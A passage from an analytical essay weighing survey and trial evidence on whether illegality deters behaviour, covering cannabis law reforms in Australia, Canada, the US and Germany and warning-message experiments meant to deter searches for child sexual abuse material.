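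If few abstainers expect to start, that counts against deterrence. If many do, the result is harder to interpret because legalisation removes both the penalty and the illegality. A student who feared arrest and a student who thinks people should obey the law could both say they would try marijuana if it were legal, so the hypothetical question cannot separate deterrence from obedience. The list of reasons in the 2001 survey was at least an attempt to separate them.

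Age limits also make teenagers' answers hard to interpret. Colorado and Washington, the first American states to legalise recreational use, did so in 2012 only for people aged 21 and over. A 17-year-old who answers a question about legal marijuana is probably imagining a law that would let her use it. Under the actual laws she would still be breaking the rules, although she might find it easier to get marijuana from an older brother. The same problem applies to the 17 per cent of Australian adolescents who said they would try or use cannabis if it were legal. Their answers may show how many adolescents are curious about cannabis, but they are a poor forecast of how legalisation for adults would affect teenage use.

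### How much depends on the details

Adults, too, have to guess what a legal market would look like. Mike McLaughlin, a doctoral candidate at the Yale School of Public Health, tested how much the guess matters in a study that he presented at a conference in October 2016. According to Live Science's *Would You Use Pot If It Were Legal?*, he surveyed more than 500 adults aged 21 and over in five American states where voters were about to decide on legalisation or seemed likely to do so soon. He asked them whether they would use marijuana if it were legal, and varied four details:

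- whether employers could dismiss people for using it outside work
- whether the police could arrest people for smoking it in public
- whether the state kept a record of sales
- the price, from $5 to $31 a gram.

About 20 per cent said they would use marijuana in every scenario, and 26 per cent in none. The other 54 per cent changed their answer depending on the details, so the share who would use legal marijuana could be anywhere from 20 to 74 per cent. When a survey asks only about marijuana being "legal", respondents have to fill in the details themselves, and the result averages their answers about different, unspecified laws.

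The 54 per cent figure overstates how much the legal rules matter. Price was one of the details that varied, so a person who would buy at $5 but not at $31 counts as having changed their answer, as they might with any product. People who see one scenario after another may also notice what is changing and feel they should react. Single details had much smaller effects. Protecting employees from dismissal had the largest, raising use by 9 per cent, while adding $19 to the price of a gram lowered it by 5 per cent. Many people can change their answers with little effect on the total, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. McLaughlin also did not ask who was already using marijuana, so his figures cannot show how many people would be starting.

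Still, the employer mattered more than a large rise in price. Young users in New South Wales were likewise about as likely to say that drug testing at work would make them stop as to say that prison would. Live Science notes that in 2015 Colorado's highest court ruled that employers there could still dismiss people for using marijuana in their own time, although the state had made it legal. In a state with that rule, a respondent's answer about whether she would use legal cannabis may depend on whether she thinks she could lose her job for it.

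Doctors in Australia have been able to prescribe medicinal cannabis since late 2016, and regulators had issued nearly 300,000 approvals by June 2022, according to Chiu and colleagues. Australian respondents who heard "if cannabis were legal" might therefore have pictured a pharmacy, as well as a shop or a few plants in the garden.

Researchers can also confuse legalisation with decriminalisation, as NDARC's press release shows. Its headline predicts more consumption if Australia decriminalises cannabis, but its opening sentence refers to what people would do "if use of the drug were legal". Weatherburn speaks of legalisation in one quotation and decriminalisation in another. The household survey asked about legal use. Decriminalisation removes criminal penalties for possession or use but leaves sale illegal, so users may still be fined and still have to find a dealer. People who would try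 cannabis if they could buy it in a shop may not want it under those conditions. The estimates of 4.2 and 2.6 per cent are therefore probably too high for decriminalisation. They may still have some relevance to it, because the survey question used the phrase "legal to use" and did not mention sale, so some respondents may have imagined a change in the rules only for users.

### Errors in both directions

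Even respondents who picture the right law may be wrong about what they would do. Saying "I'd try it" commits them to nothing, and the Australian question sets no time limit, so someone who might try cannabis once in ten years' time can truthfully choose that answer. People who favour legalisation may also give that answer to support the cause. Such answers make the law appear to deter more people than it does.

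Other errors make the deterrent effect look weaker. Some people will not admit to a stranger that they are interested in an illegal drug. EKOS Research Associates warn that questions like theirs can lead people to understate their marijuana use, but argue that this is less likely when so many Canadians consider the drug socially acceptable. This argument is only moderately convincing, since 48 per cent of the sample considered it acceptable and 32 per cent did not. It is weaker still for children under 16, only 19 per cent of whom considered it acceptable. It is also unknown what people who never answer surveys would say. Roughly half of the people AIHW selected in each wave between 2001 and 2019 did not respond, and the survey leaves out people without a permanent address, who may use more drugs than average.

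A less obvious source of error is that respondents imagine a change in the law with everything else held constant. A woman who has no wish to try cannabis may feel differently once her friends keep it at home. She also cannot easily allow for the effects of cheaper cannabis or advertising. Chiu and colleagues point out that a commercial industry would have an incentive to increase the number of daily users. Stated intentions leave out most of these effects, so they may predict the immediate response to legalisation better than the response ten years later.

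Nobody can tell from the surveys alone which errors are larger. The surveys are better evidence of the direction of a change in use than of its size. When Ipsos asked users what they would do, 13 per cent expected to use more and 1 per cent to use less. It is hard to think of a bias that would produce so lopsided a result if legalisation were going to reduce use. But people cannot reliably predict whether their own use would rise a little or a lot.

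### When attitudes change and the law does not

The Australian answers changed a great deal between 2010 and 2019, while recreational cannabis remained illegal. The share of people who said they would try it if it were legal rose from 5.3 to 9.5 per cent, according to AIHW. Among 14- to 19-year-olds in Victoria, the share who said they would not use it even if it were legal fell from 73 to 64 per cent, AIHW told the state's parliament.

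Chiu and colleagues examined the trend in answers from 158,395 adults across seven waves of the survey between 2001 and 2019. Their model separates the effect of the survey year from the effects of age and year of birth, so an ageing population cannot account for the result. The model estimates odds, here the number of people who say they would try cannabis for each person who says they would not use it. Converted from the model's coefficients, these odds more than tripled between 2007 and 2019. The odds of saying one would use cannabis more often rose by a factor of more than two and a half. Actual use rose much less. The odds of using cannabis at least weekly increased by about a fifth from their lowest point in 2013 to 2019.

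The shift in intentions began years before Australia legalised medicinal cannabis in 2016, so legalisation cannot have started it. Chiu and colleagues suggest that Australians were responding to news of legalisation in the United States and to sympathetic stories about patients. They think growing public support may have persuaded the government to allow medicinal use.

Taken at face value, the figures imply that the ban was preventing more use in 2019 than in 2010. Reported use stayed roughly level while the share of people who said they would use legal cannabis rose, so the gap between U₀ and U₁ widened. Yet the ban had not become any stricter. People may have become more willing to admit an interest they had always had, or their other reasons for abstaining may have weakened. Suppose that in 2007 a man avoided cannabis both because he thought it would damage his mind and because it was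 illegal. If he no longer believed in the damage by 2019, illegality would have become the decisive reason he abstained, even though neither the law nor his behavior had changed.

Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and Australian attitudes to cannabis have continued to soften. In 2022–2023, for the first time, more people supported legalising cannabis for personal use than supported heavier penalties for selling it, according to AIHW's *How has support for tobacco and e‑cigarette policies changed since 2019?*. About 45 per cent supported legalisation and 33 per cent opposed it. Drug use has changed little. The 2025 wave, which AIHW released on 26 November 2026, found that 18.3 per cent of Australians had used an illicit drug in the past year, most commonly cannabis. Xinhua's *Over 50 pct of Australians have used illicit drugs in their lifetime* (2026) compares this with 17.9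 per cent in 2022–2023 and 16.7 per cent in 2001. How many people the law restrains depends on what else they believe about cannabis, so the answers young people in New South Wales gave in 2001 are a poor guide to how many the same law restrains today.

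## What happened when cannabis laws changed

When a government changes its cannabis law, researchers can compare what people said they would do with what they then did. Decriminalisation mainly weakens the threat of punishment, while legalisation also lifts the ban and usually brings lawful supply. If young people's answers in New South Wales in 2001 are a good guide, legalisation should have a larger effect than decriminalisation, which should change little because only 10 per cent of never-users cited fear of the police.

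### Decriminalisation

About a dozen American states decriminalised possession of small amounts of marijuana in the 1970s. *Do Citizens Accurately Perceive Marijuana Sanction Risks?* (MacCoun, Pacula and colleagues, 2008) reviews the studies that followed. Most of the early ones found no statistically significant effect on use. The most ambitious compared high school seniors in states that changed their laws with seniors elsewhere through the late 1970s. One study did find that cities in decriminalised states had more hospital emergencies involving marijuana and fewer involving other drugs, which might mean that some people had switched from harder drugs to marijuana.

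In 1987, South Australia began issuing fines and infringement notices to people caught with small amounts of cannabis. According to Weatherburn, weekly use grew no faster there afterwards than in the rest of the country. The share of people who had ever tried cannabis grew faster than the national average, but no faster than in some states that kept full prohibition, such as Tasmania.

In 1976, the Netherlands adopted a written policy of not enforcing its cannabis ban against people with 30 grams or less. Use did not change measurably over the following decade, but it rose after the mid-1980s as the number of coffee shops selling cannabis grew. MacCoun and Peter Reuter tentatively attributed the rise to the shops. If they are right, making cannabis easy to buy increased use more than removing the threat of punishment did.

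Weatherburn thinks that people who favour decriminalisation read too much into results like these. He objects that the South Australian study was too small. It had only a 27 per cent chance of detecting a rise of three percentage points in weekly use, and a 15 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of use among 14- to 29-year-olds, so it is almost no evidence that use stayed the same. He also points out that softening a penalty may have little effect if the police hardly enforced the old one, and that simple before-and-after comparisons leave out other influences, such as changes in price.

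Several later studies that controlled for more of these influences found that use was higher where penalties were lighter. Weatherburn singles out an Australian study by Damrongplasit and colleagues, who allowed for the possibility that cannabis users move to more lenient states. This adjustment raised their estimate of the effect from about 5 per cent to 16.3 per cent. The increase is surprising, because if users were moving to lenient states, the unadjusted figure should have been too high. The larger estimate therefore needs more support before anyone relies on it. Other studies found little effect. One from 2004 found an effect only among men over 25, and none on how often existing users took the drug.

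Weatherburn says that last result is hard to reconcile with interviews in New South Wales, in which more than 90 per cent of weekly users said they would at least consider using more if cannabis were legal. But the interviewers asked about legal cannabis, not about a lighter penalty for buying it from a dealer.

### Whether people knew the law

A lighter penalty can weaken deterrence only if people hear about it. MacCoun and colleagues tested this with a large American household survey that asked adults to name the maximum penalty in their own state for a first offence of possessing an ounce of marijuana or less. In 2001, 31 per cent of people in the decriminalised states named a possible jail sentence, compared with 33 per cent in the other states. Roughly three in ten in each group said they did not know, and about 6 per cent named a mandatory jail sentence, which no state imposed.

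The public was not entirely to blame, because the label "decriminalised" had lost much of its meaning. Five of the 12 states that researchers called decriminalised still treated possession as a crime in 2001, while seven states without the label did not. Pacula, Chriqui and King found in *Marijuana Decriminalization* that they could not identify the decriminalised states from their statutes. But when MacCoun and colleagues regrouped the states by their actual penalties, the gap was still only about two percentage points.

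People who had used marijuana in the past year knew more about the penalties than adults in general. Among these users, the odds of naming a fine or probation rather than jail were about 1.9 times as high in states with no jail penalty as in other states, after adjustment for other differences. The ratio for adults in general was about 1.4. Users have more reason to learn the penalty, and a lighter one would most directly affect their behaviour, so other people's ignorance matters somewhat less than the headline figures suggest.

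Ignorance of the law may help explain weak results from recent decades, but it does not explain the early ones. In states that changed their laws between April 1976 and July 1977, the share of high school seniors who thought possession could lead to jail fell from 58 per cent in 1976 to 18 per cent in 1980, while in states that made no change it fell only from 39 to 35 per cent. The samples from the states that changed their laws were small (135 and 91 students), but a fall of 40 points is too large to be chance. These students had noticed the new law, and the early studies still found no increase in use.

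MacCoun and colleagues call it a puzzle that earlier studies found no effect when people knew about the change, while some later studies found one when people barely knew how penalties differed between states. They conclude that either some of the studies are wrong or researchers do not understand the psychology of deterrence well enough. The first explanation seems more likely, at least for some of the later studies, since a difference in penalties that hardly anyone knows about should not change what many people do.

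Few young Australians cited fear of punishment in 2001, which fits the early finding that easing the punishment changed little. MacCoun and colleagues also note that illegality itself may influence people, whatever the size of the penalty. Cannabis remains illegal under decriminalisation, so these results cannot show whether the larger group of never-users who cited illegality, 29 per cent, would have acted differently if it had been legal.

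### Canada's forecast and what followed

Canada legalised recreational cannabis for adults on 17 October 2018. Statistics Canada's *National Cannabis Survey, second quarter 2018* (2018) reports that 82 per cent of people surveyed that May and June thought they were unlikely to try cannabis or use more of it after legalisation. Among people who had used it in the past three months, 28 per cent said they were likely to use more, and 6 per cent of everyone else said they were likely to use it.

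These answers give a forecast that later rounds of the same survey can check. Rotermann (2021), in *Looking back from 2020, how cannabis use and related behaviours changed*, puts use in the past three months at 14.0 per cent of people aged 15 and over in early 2018. The other 86.0 per cent were not using cannabis. If 6 per cent of them started and nobody stopped, the new level would be

14.0 + (0.06 × 86.0) = 19.2 per cent.

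The measured figure was 17.5 per cent in early 2019 and 20.0 per cent in late 2020. The forecast rises to 21 per cent if it starts from the 16 per cent who reported use in the May–June round. Both forecasts fall within the margin of error for late 2020 (18.3 to 21.8 per cent).

This is a surprisingly good result for a question about a law that did not yet exist, but the forecast looks accurate partly because it counts only the roughly 9.5 per cent of the population who said they were likely to change. Since 18 per cent did not say they were unlikely to change, another 8 or 9 per cent must have given a less definite answer, presumably "maybe". If all of those were non-users who went on to use cannabis, the forecast would be nearly 30 per cent, far above what happened, so in Canada the firm answers were the useful ones. The New South Wales figures had the same ambiguity.

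The survey also did not follow the same people over time. Some who said they were likely to try cannabis may never have done so, and some who had ruled it out may have tried it. Somebody who tried it once in 2018 and disliked it would not count as a user in 2020. Errors like these can cancel out in the total, so the forecast could be right about the number of users even if it was wrong about many individuals.

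An older forecast was about as accurate. The 2016 survey by EKOS Research Associates implied that past-year use would rise from 22 to about 27 per cent after legalisation. In Health Canada's survey, according to Insurance Portal's *Number of Canadians smoking cannabis is on the decline*, past-year use for non-medical purposes rose from 22 per cent in 2018 to 26 per cent in 2024. But that result came eight years after the forecast, and EKOS had not asked respondents to look that far ahead.

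The rise was not immediate. Statistics Canada (2019) found that use was still about 15 per cent in November and December 2018, similar to the level before legalisation. In the same survey, almost one in five Canadians said they thought they would use cannabis in the next three months, and use in the next round was 17.5 per cent. People seem to be reasonably good at predicting their own use a few months ahead under a law already in force.

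It is harder to say whether existing users did what they expected. If 28 per cent of them used more, they would make up about 4 per cent of the population. The share of people using daily or almost daily rose by less than that, from 5.4 to 7.9 per cent, but a person can use more without using daily. In both years about four in ten users took cannabis daily or almost daily, so frequent use grew roughly in step with the number of users. In an Ipsos poll in the month of legalisation, only 13 per cent of users expected to use more. Because the two forecasts differ by a factor of two in the same year, the outcome would probably fit at least one of them.

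### Adults and minors

The increase among Canadians was clearest in people over 25, as Rotermann's figures for use in the past three months show.

| Age | Early 2018 | Early 2019 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 17 | too unreliable to publish | too unreliable to publish | 19.2% |
| 18 to 24 | 28.1% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
| 25 to 44 | 21.4% | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| 45 and over | 7.0% | 10.3% | 10.5% |
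| All | 14.0% | 17.5% | 20.0% |

Between early 2018 and late 2020, cannabis use rose by about 9 percentage points among 25- to 44-year-olds and 3.5 points among those aged 45 and over, relative increases of 42 and 50 per cent. Use among 18- to 24-year-olds rose by 7.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Rotermann describes their use as unchanged, but that is too strong, because the sample was so small that a real increase of that size could easily have failed to reach significance.

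The national figures are almost no use for tracking cannabis use among minors. The estimate of 19.2 per cent for 15- to 17-year-olds has an error range of 10 to 34 per cent, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Québec's larger survey is more useful. Institut de la statistique du Québec's *After increasing between 2018 and 2021, cannabis use is now on a* (2026) reports that past-year use among 15- to 20-year-olds fell from 28 per cent in 2018 to 19 per cent in 2025, while use in the whole population rose from 14 to 17 per cent. The fall began only after 2021, so legalisation was probably not its immediate cause. Québec has also sold cannabis only to people aged 21 and over since 2020, so this whole age group is still under a ban.

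More recent national data also show that the growth has stopped, at least for now. Health Canada's *Canadian Substance Use Survey* found that cannabis use in 2025 was similar to 2023 overall and lower among 15- to 24-year-olds.

Rotermann notes that consumption also rose in most American jurisdictions that allowed both recreational use and shops, and that people aged 25 and over account for much of the increase. The results for young people are mixed. Specka and colleagues cite some studies that found no link between legalisation and youth use in Europe, Uruguay, the United States or Canada, and others that found increases.

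The age pattern gives a reason to doubt stated intentions. In Australia, young people are much more likely than older people to say they would use legal cannabis, but in Canada the clearest increases in use were among older people. One explanation is that a young person who wanted cannabis in 2018 could usually get some from a friend, while a mildly curious 50-year-old had nobody to ask until a shop opened.

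### What else changed in Canada

Legalisation created a new retail industry as well as removing a legal threat, so the accurate forecast does not show that illegality had been holding back 5 or 6 per cent of Canadians. The number of legal shops grew nearly eightfold between the end of 2018 and the end of 2020, and Statistics Canada's *Canada’s cannabis business since legalization* (2026) counts 3,295 cannabis retailers with employees at the end of 2025. Legal sales of edible products began in December 2019. According to Rotermann, legal sellers were also better able to compete with illegal ones on price, convenience and choice by late 2020. Any of these changes could have attracted customers who had never cared about the law.

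Lower prices raise consumption whether or not a product is legal. Advertising could raise it further, although Canada restricts cannabis advertising. In a country that let cannabis companies advertise freely, a comparison of use before and after legalization would be even harder to interpret.

Comparing provinces gives a rough way to separate the effect of shops from the effect of the law, because legalisation was national but shops were spread unevenly. Ontario and British Columbia had the largest increases in legal shops, from none or almost none to hundreds. Between early 2018 and late 2020, use rose from 13.5 to 23.1 per cent in Ontario and from 17.1 to 24.8 per cent in British Columbia. In Québec, it went from 10.4 to 10.6 per cent. This suggests that shops mattered more than legalisation itself.

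The timing in Ontario complicates that conclusion. Use there had already reached 20.0 per cent by early 2019, when few of the new shops can have opened. Ontarians could buy cannabis legally online by then, and publicity about legalisation may have encouraged some to try it. But many may also have been waiting for the law to change.

Legalisation may not have caused all of the national increase. According to CCSA's *New Data Shows 40% More Canadians Using Cannabis* (2026), the share of Canadians using cannabis in a given year had been rising since at least 2008, and went from just over 21 per cent in 2017 to nearly 29 per cent in 2023. If use would have kept rising without the new law, a before-and-after comparison overstates the law's effect. The late-2020 survey also took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, and at a different time of year from the earlier two.

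People may also have become more honest about using cannabis. If one user in ten denied it in early 2018 and nobody did in late 2020, the true figure for 2018 would be 15.6 per cent, and greater honesty would account for about a quarter of the apparent rise. Rotermann reports some evidence from Health Canada's surveys that Canadians did become more willing to disclose their use, but the size of the effect is unknown.

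### Separating access from illegality

Two economists tried to measure how much of the effect of a ban comes from illegality itself and how much from the difficulty of finding a seller. Jacobi and Sovinsky, in *Marijuana on Main Street?*, used the Australian household survey from 2001, 2004 and 2007, and limited their sample to people aged 16 to 60. They start from the observation that a person uses cannabis only if she can get it and wants it:

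share who use = share with access × share of those with access who want it.

They counted people as having access if, for example, they had used cannabis or been offered it in the past year, or said it would be easy to get. By their main definition, 53 per cent had access. About 25 per cent of those people used cannabis, or 13.1 per cent of the whole sample.

Nobody can observe whether the other 47 per cent would use cannabis if they could get it. They probably want it less than people who have access, because people who want a drug look for it. Jacobi and Sovinsky corrected for this by estimating access and use together. They relied on two factors that should affect how easy cannabis is to find but not how much a person would enjoy it: the average temperature, which affects growing conditions, and whether the person lives in a major city. To check this assumption, they looked at people who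 had been offered cannabis and did not need to search for it. Neither factor predicted use in that group.

With the correction, Jacobi and Sovinsky estimate that about 10 per cent of the people without access would use cannabis if they could easily get it. That would raise total use from 13.1 to 18.0 per cent even if cannabis remained illegal. Making it legal as well would raise total use to 19.4 per cent. Easier access therefore accounts for 4.9 of the 6.3 percentage points of increase, and legal status for only 1.4. They also found that ignoring access doubles the estimated response to legal status.

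If access matters this much, legalisation should have the largest relative effect on people who had little access before. The model predicts a 67 per cent rise among people aged 30 and over, and a much smaller one among younger people, about 70 per cent of whom already had access. A similar pattern later appeared in Canada, although the two countries differ too much for this to be a strict test.

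The model did less well on minors. It predicts that underage use would rise from 25.1 to 33.7 per cent if cannabis became easy for them to get but stayed illegal for them. Preventing that increase would take a price of about $158 a gram, roughly four times what it was. But a shop that checks customers' ages does not make cannabis easy for minors to get, and in Québec use among 15- to 20-year-olds has fallen.

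A more serious problem with using this study to test premise 1 is that Jacobi and Sovinsky estimated the effect of illegality indirectly, using the same kind of survey answer that we would have to trust to accept premise 1. They treated the law as a burden on anyone who said that fear of legal consequences had influenced their decision never to use cannabis, or that they would try it if it were legal. Only people who have never used cannabis can give the first answer, so the measure is bound to correlate with not using it. That should make illegality look more important than it is, yet the estimate is small.

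Other errors work in the opposite direction. Some people may never have looked for a seller because doing so was illegal, and the model would count them as lacking access. Others, as in the interviews with young Swedes, may think cannabis is dangerous because the law forbids it, and would not mention the law. The split between 4.9 and 1.4 points is therefore uncertain. Poor access is also largely an effect of prohibition, so the study does not show that the ban did little. By its figures, Australia's ban kept roughly a third of potential users from using cannabis, mostly because they could not easily get it.

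### Germany, where legalisation came without shops

Germany's reform is a better test of whether illegality deters use, because it changed the law for users without creating a retail market. Since 1 April 2024, adults have been allowed to possess cannabis, grow it at home, or get it through tightly regulated growers' clubs. The government had announced plans for licensed shops, but the final law left them for a possible second stage.

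Specka and colleagues surveyed 143 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Essen in 2022, before the change, and 117 different patients between October 2024 and April 2025, after it. Most had depression or another mood disorder. The researchers excluded people with psychosis or a current addiction other than to nicotine. More than 60 per cent of each group had tried cannabis.

After the law changed, the share of patients who named illegality or its consequences as their main reason for not using cannabis fell from 11.2 to 1.7 per cent. Fear of a police investigation fell from 4.5 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, past cannabis use and other characteristics. Patients were as worried as before about their mental health, jobs and driving licences.

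They did not become keener to use cannabis. The share who said they would not buy it even from a licensed shop rose from 59 to 72 per cent. In the second group, about 1 per cent were willing to grow their own and 3 per cent to join a club. In the first group, 29 per cent had used cannabis in the past year, compared with 23 per cent in the second.

A reason for abstaining went away, and there is no sign that more people used cannabis. This is what one would expect if people cited illegality as a reason but rarely abstained because of it. But the sample is too small to prove this, since the margin of error on the change in past-year use is about 11 percentage points either way. If everyone who named the law had taken up cannabis, use could have risen by at most 11 points, and a rise that large is very unlikely given these figures. If only a quarter of them had, use would have risen by about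 3 points, which a survey of this size could not have detected.

The patients may also differ from the general public. Many had good medical reasons to avoid cannabis, so the law would have had little effect on their choice. Refusals were much more common in the second round, apparently because another study was recruiting on the same wards. The legal threat had also been weak for decades, because prosecutors had been free to drop cases involving small amounts since 1994. Even so, some patients in 2022 still named the law. Patients who had used cannabis in the past year named it at least as often as abstainers did (11 and 7 per cent across both rounds), though it had evidently not stopped them.

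### How far the first premise holds

Premise 1 holds better for stated intentions than for stated reasons. About as many Canadians said they were likely to use legal cannabis as became new users within two years. In Australia and Germany, far more people cited the law as a reason for abstaining than seem to have abstained because of it.

In Jacobi and Sovinsky's sample, about 17 per cent of non-users, or 15 per cent of the whole sample, said that the law influenced them or that they would try cannabis if it were legal. Jacobi and Sovinsky estimate that ending the illegality would add users equal to 1.4 per cent of the sample, or about a tenth of the number who gave those answers. In the 2001 survey, the share of never-users who probably expected to use legal cannabis was about a quarter of the share who cited illegality. Both ratios are uncertain, but if 29 per cent of abstainers cite a law,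 we should expect the law alone to be restraining perhaps 3 to 7 per cent of all abstainers.

Stated intentions came close to what happened in Canada because the survey question and the reform both combined a change in the law with the arrival of a legal market, but they do not show which of the two people were responding to. The Dutch coffee shops, the flat figures in Québec and the Australian model all suggest that it was largely the market. Ontario's early rise is the main evidence against this. When many people say in a survey that they would do something "if it were legal", they may therefore mean that they would do it if it were easy. A ban that leaves the thing easy to get could lack most of the effect the survey seems to predict.

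## Experiments that tell internet users an act is illegal

Premise 2 assumes that illegality affects other acts the same way it affects cannabis use. Changes in drug law cannot test this, and they reach everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Online, researchers can tell randomly chosen visitors that what they are about to do may be illegal, tell other visitors nothing, and count how many in each group go ahead. They also don't have to rely on what people say about their own motives.

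Most of these experiments aim to stop people from looking for child sexual abuse material. Since most people consider that far worse than smoking cannabis, the results may not apply to laws against acts that people think trivial.

### The Australian trials

For their trials, Jeremy Prichard of the University of Tasmania and his colleagues built a working bodybuilding website called GetFit and advertised it on social media to young Australian men, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime-prevention programmes. On the site they placed a fake advertisement for lawful but borderline pornography, because law and research ethics ruled out anything closer to abuse material. They randomly assigned visitors who clicked the advertisement either to go straight to the front page of the fake pornography site or to first see a warning that filled the screen until they dismissed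 it. The front page had an "enter" button that led only to a maintenance notice, and the researchers counted who clicked it. The visitors did not know they were in a study.

The first trial ran from November 2017 to April 2019 and included 419 visitors. *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 per cent of those who saw no warning turned back, compared with 38 to 52 per cent of those who saw one of four warnings. The most effective warning read "Viewing this material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest". The second most effective said that police may trace users through their IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. The other two concerned harm to the viewer and harm to the women shown.

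The researchers report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of turning back are the number of people who turned back divided by the number who tried to enter. The counts below reproduce the published results for the illegality warning.

| Group | Turned back | Tried to enter | Odds of turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning (100 people) | 27 | 73 | 27 ÷ 73 = 0.370 |
| Illegality warning (99 people) | 52 | 47 | 52 ÷ 47 = 1.106 |

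The odds ratio is 1.106 ÷ 0.370 = 2.99, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the warning made no difference. The odds of turning back therefore roughly tripled, while the share of people who turned back nearly doubled. For the warning about tracing, the ratio was 2.64. Neither figure is precise, because the groups were small. The true ratio for the illegality warning could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 5.4, so the trial does not show which warning works better.

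*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports a second trial, in which the fake site offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers randomly assigned 528 visitors to see no warning, a text warning, or the same text with a nine-second animation. Sixty per cent of the visitors who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 43 per cent of those who saw the text alone and 38 per cent of those who saw it with the animation. The odds of trying to enter were 1.98 times as high with no warning as with the text alone, and 2.45 times as high as with the text and animation.

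This trial is the closest of them all to using AI to make fake nudes, since both involve a man deciding what to do with a woman's picture. But nobody uploaded anything, and some of the men who clicked "enter" may have had no picture to share and only wanted to see what was on the site.

*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports a third trial, which compared threats with offers of help. Three quarters of visitors who saw no message tried to enter the site, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of those who saw one. The odds ratios for not trying to enter, relative to seeing no message, were 5.02 for a threat with a picture, 4.06 for an offer of help in text alone and 3.05 for an offer of help with a picture. The threat had the largest effect, but the difference between it and the text-only offer of help is small enough to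 be due to chance.

In the three trials, between about a quarter and a half fewer people continued when they saw warnings about the law or the police.

### Why people turned back

The warnings interrupted people as well as telling them about the law. Every warning in the first trial also opened with the same sentence about the models' apparent age. Unwarned visitors never saw that sentence, and it alone may have put some men off.

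The harm warnings provide a rough check, because they interrupted people in the same way as the illegality warning and opened with the same sentence. The weaker harm warning turned back 38 per cent of people, 11 percentage points more than no warning. The illegality warning turned back 14 points more than that. So perhaps a little over half of its effect came from mentioning the law and arrest, although the groups are too small to be sure.

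In the image-sharing trial, warned visitors could turn back at the warning or at the front page, while unwarned visitors could turn back only at the front page. Of the 177 men who saw the text warning, 98 continued to the front page, and 76 of those (78 per cent) tried to enter. Of the unwarned men who reached the front page, 64 per cent tried to enter. The visitors who left at the warning were evidently less interested on the whole, and some of them would have left at the front page anyway. The researchers' main comparison allows for this because it counts everyone who clicked the advertisement.

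It is harder to say whether the men feared punishment or were unwilling to break the law. The illegality warning in the first trial mentioned arrest, so that trial cannot separate the two motives. The image-sharing trial separates them better, because its text warning called the sharing of certain images a crime without mentioning any penalty, while its animated warning also showed a man being arrested. The difference between the two warnings' results, 43 and 38 per cent, is small enough to be chance. This fits the 2001 cannabis survey, in which many more never-users cited illegality than fear of the police. But the text warning also displayed an endorsement from Australia's online safety regulator, which some visitors may have taken as a sign that the authorities were watching.

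If an offer of counselling stops nearly as many people as a threat, perhaps any serious message would work. But an offer of help with a sexual interest in children may also make it clear to readers that the material is wrong and probably illegal.

The trials also do not measure the effect of a ban, U₀ − U₁, because warned and unwarned visitors lived under the same law, and the pornography was lawful. The researchers changed only what some visitors believed, or had in mind, at one moment. The trials are therefore good evidence that a belief about illegality can change what people do, which the cannabis surveys could not establish. But a new law changes behavior in this way only if people hear about it and remember it.

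### Warnings on real search engines

The largest study of people searching for actual abuse material comes from Google, which has shown a warning box above the results of such searches since 2013. In February 2025 the company replaced a box that mainly explained how to report illegal material with one that stressed the consequences of searching for it and offered anonymous help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that received the new box with about 372,000 in five countries that had no box. Three of the researchers work for Google.

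They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in countries with the new box) − (change in comparison countries).

Subtracting the second change removes trends common to both groups. The researchers found that the share of sessions with another such search fell by 3.8 percentage points (margin of error 2.6 to 5.0), and by 5.6 points when they included only European countries.

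These figures are not directly comparable with the larger Australian ones, because Google compared a new warning with an old one and both told users that the material was illegal. The 3.8 points therefore measure the benefit of better wording and an offer of help. The effect of showing a warning rather than none might be much larger.

The method also depends on the two groups of countries following the same trend, and the researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change to check this. In the fifth week after the launch, a former politician was arrested in Denmark. Many people apparently searched for news of the case, which distorted the comparison. Google's count therefore includes some people who are not looking for abuse material.

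Since February 2021, Pornhub has shown British users a warning after suspicious searches, and it added a chatbot in March 2022. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that such searches declined over the period studied, and that most sessions with one warning contained no second suspicious search. But the evaluation had no data from before the first warning and no comparison group. Some users would have stopped after one search anyway, as 27 per cent of the men in the first Australian trial turned back without a warning.

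A threat to trace users is much less believable on the dark web, where people use the Tor network to hide their addresses. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment there on Ahmia, a search engine that blocks searches for abuse material and shows a link to an anonymous self-help programme instead. Over 140 days in 2025, Ahmia handled 19.6 million searches and blocked 3.1 million of them. For the second half, the researchers replaced the old warning page with a new layout and nine different messages.

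The main outcome was the share of warnings that led to a click on a help page, which rose from 8.7 to 15.7 per cent. On days when the search engine assigned messages at random, the share was 12.2 per cent for a neutral message in the new layout, so roughly half of the increase probably came from the layout. Messages about harm to children drew the most clicks, and those about illegality and its consequences did moderately well. These results partly answer a point made by Safe Online (2026), a funder of research on child protection, that most warnings stress illegality although little is known about whether that leads people to seek help.

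People who click on a help page may still continue their search. Ó Ciardha and colleagues found no detectable change in the share of searches that Ahmia had to block. Their best estimate is that the odds of a search being blocked fell by 8 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a 25 per cent fall to a 13 per cent rise. Blocked searches had already fallen by more than half between 2017 and 2024, so the people still making them may have been unusually persistent. And since Ahmia showed some warning throughout, we cannot tell from the experiment how many people would have searched without one.

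People who search for this material describe a larger effect than the search data show. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 of them, in which three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. That figure combines reflecting with changing, and the search data show no clear sign that people stopped. Interviews with offenders suggest an even weaker effect than the search data do. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never come across an online warning, and those who had seen one closed the page or carried on. But anyone whom a warning had stopped for good would have been less likely to be in that study.

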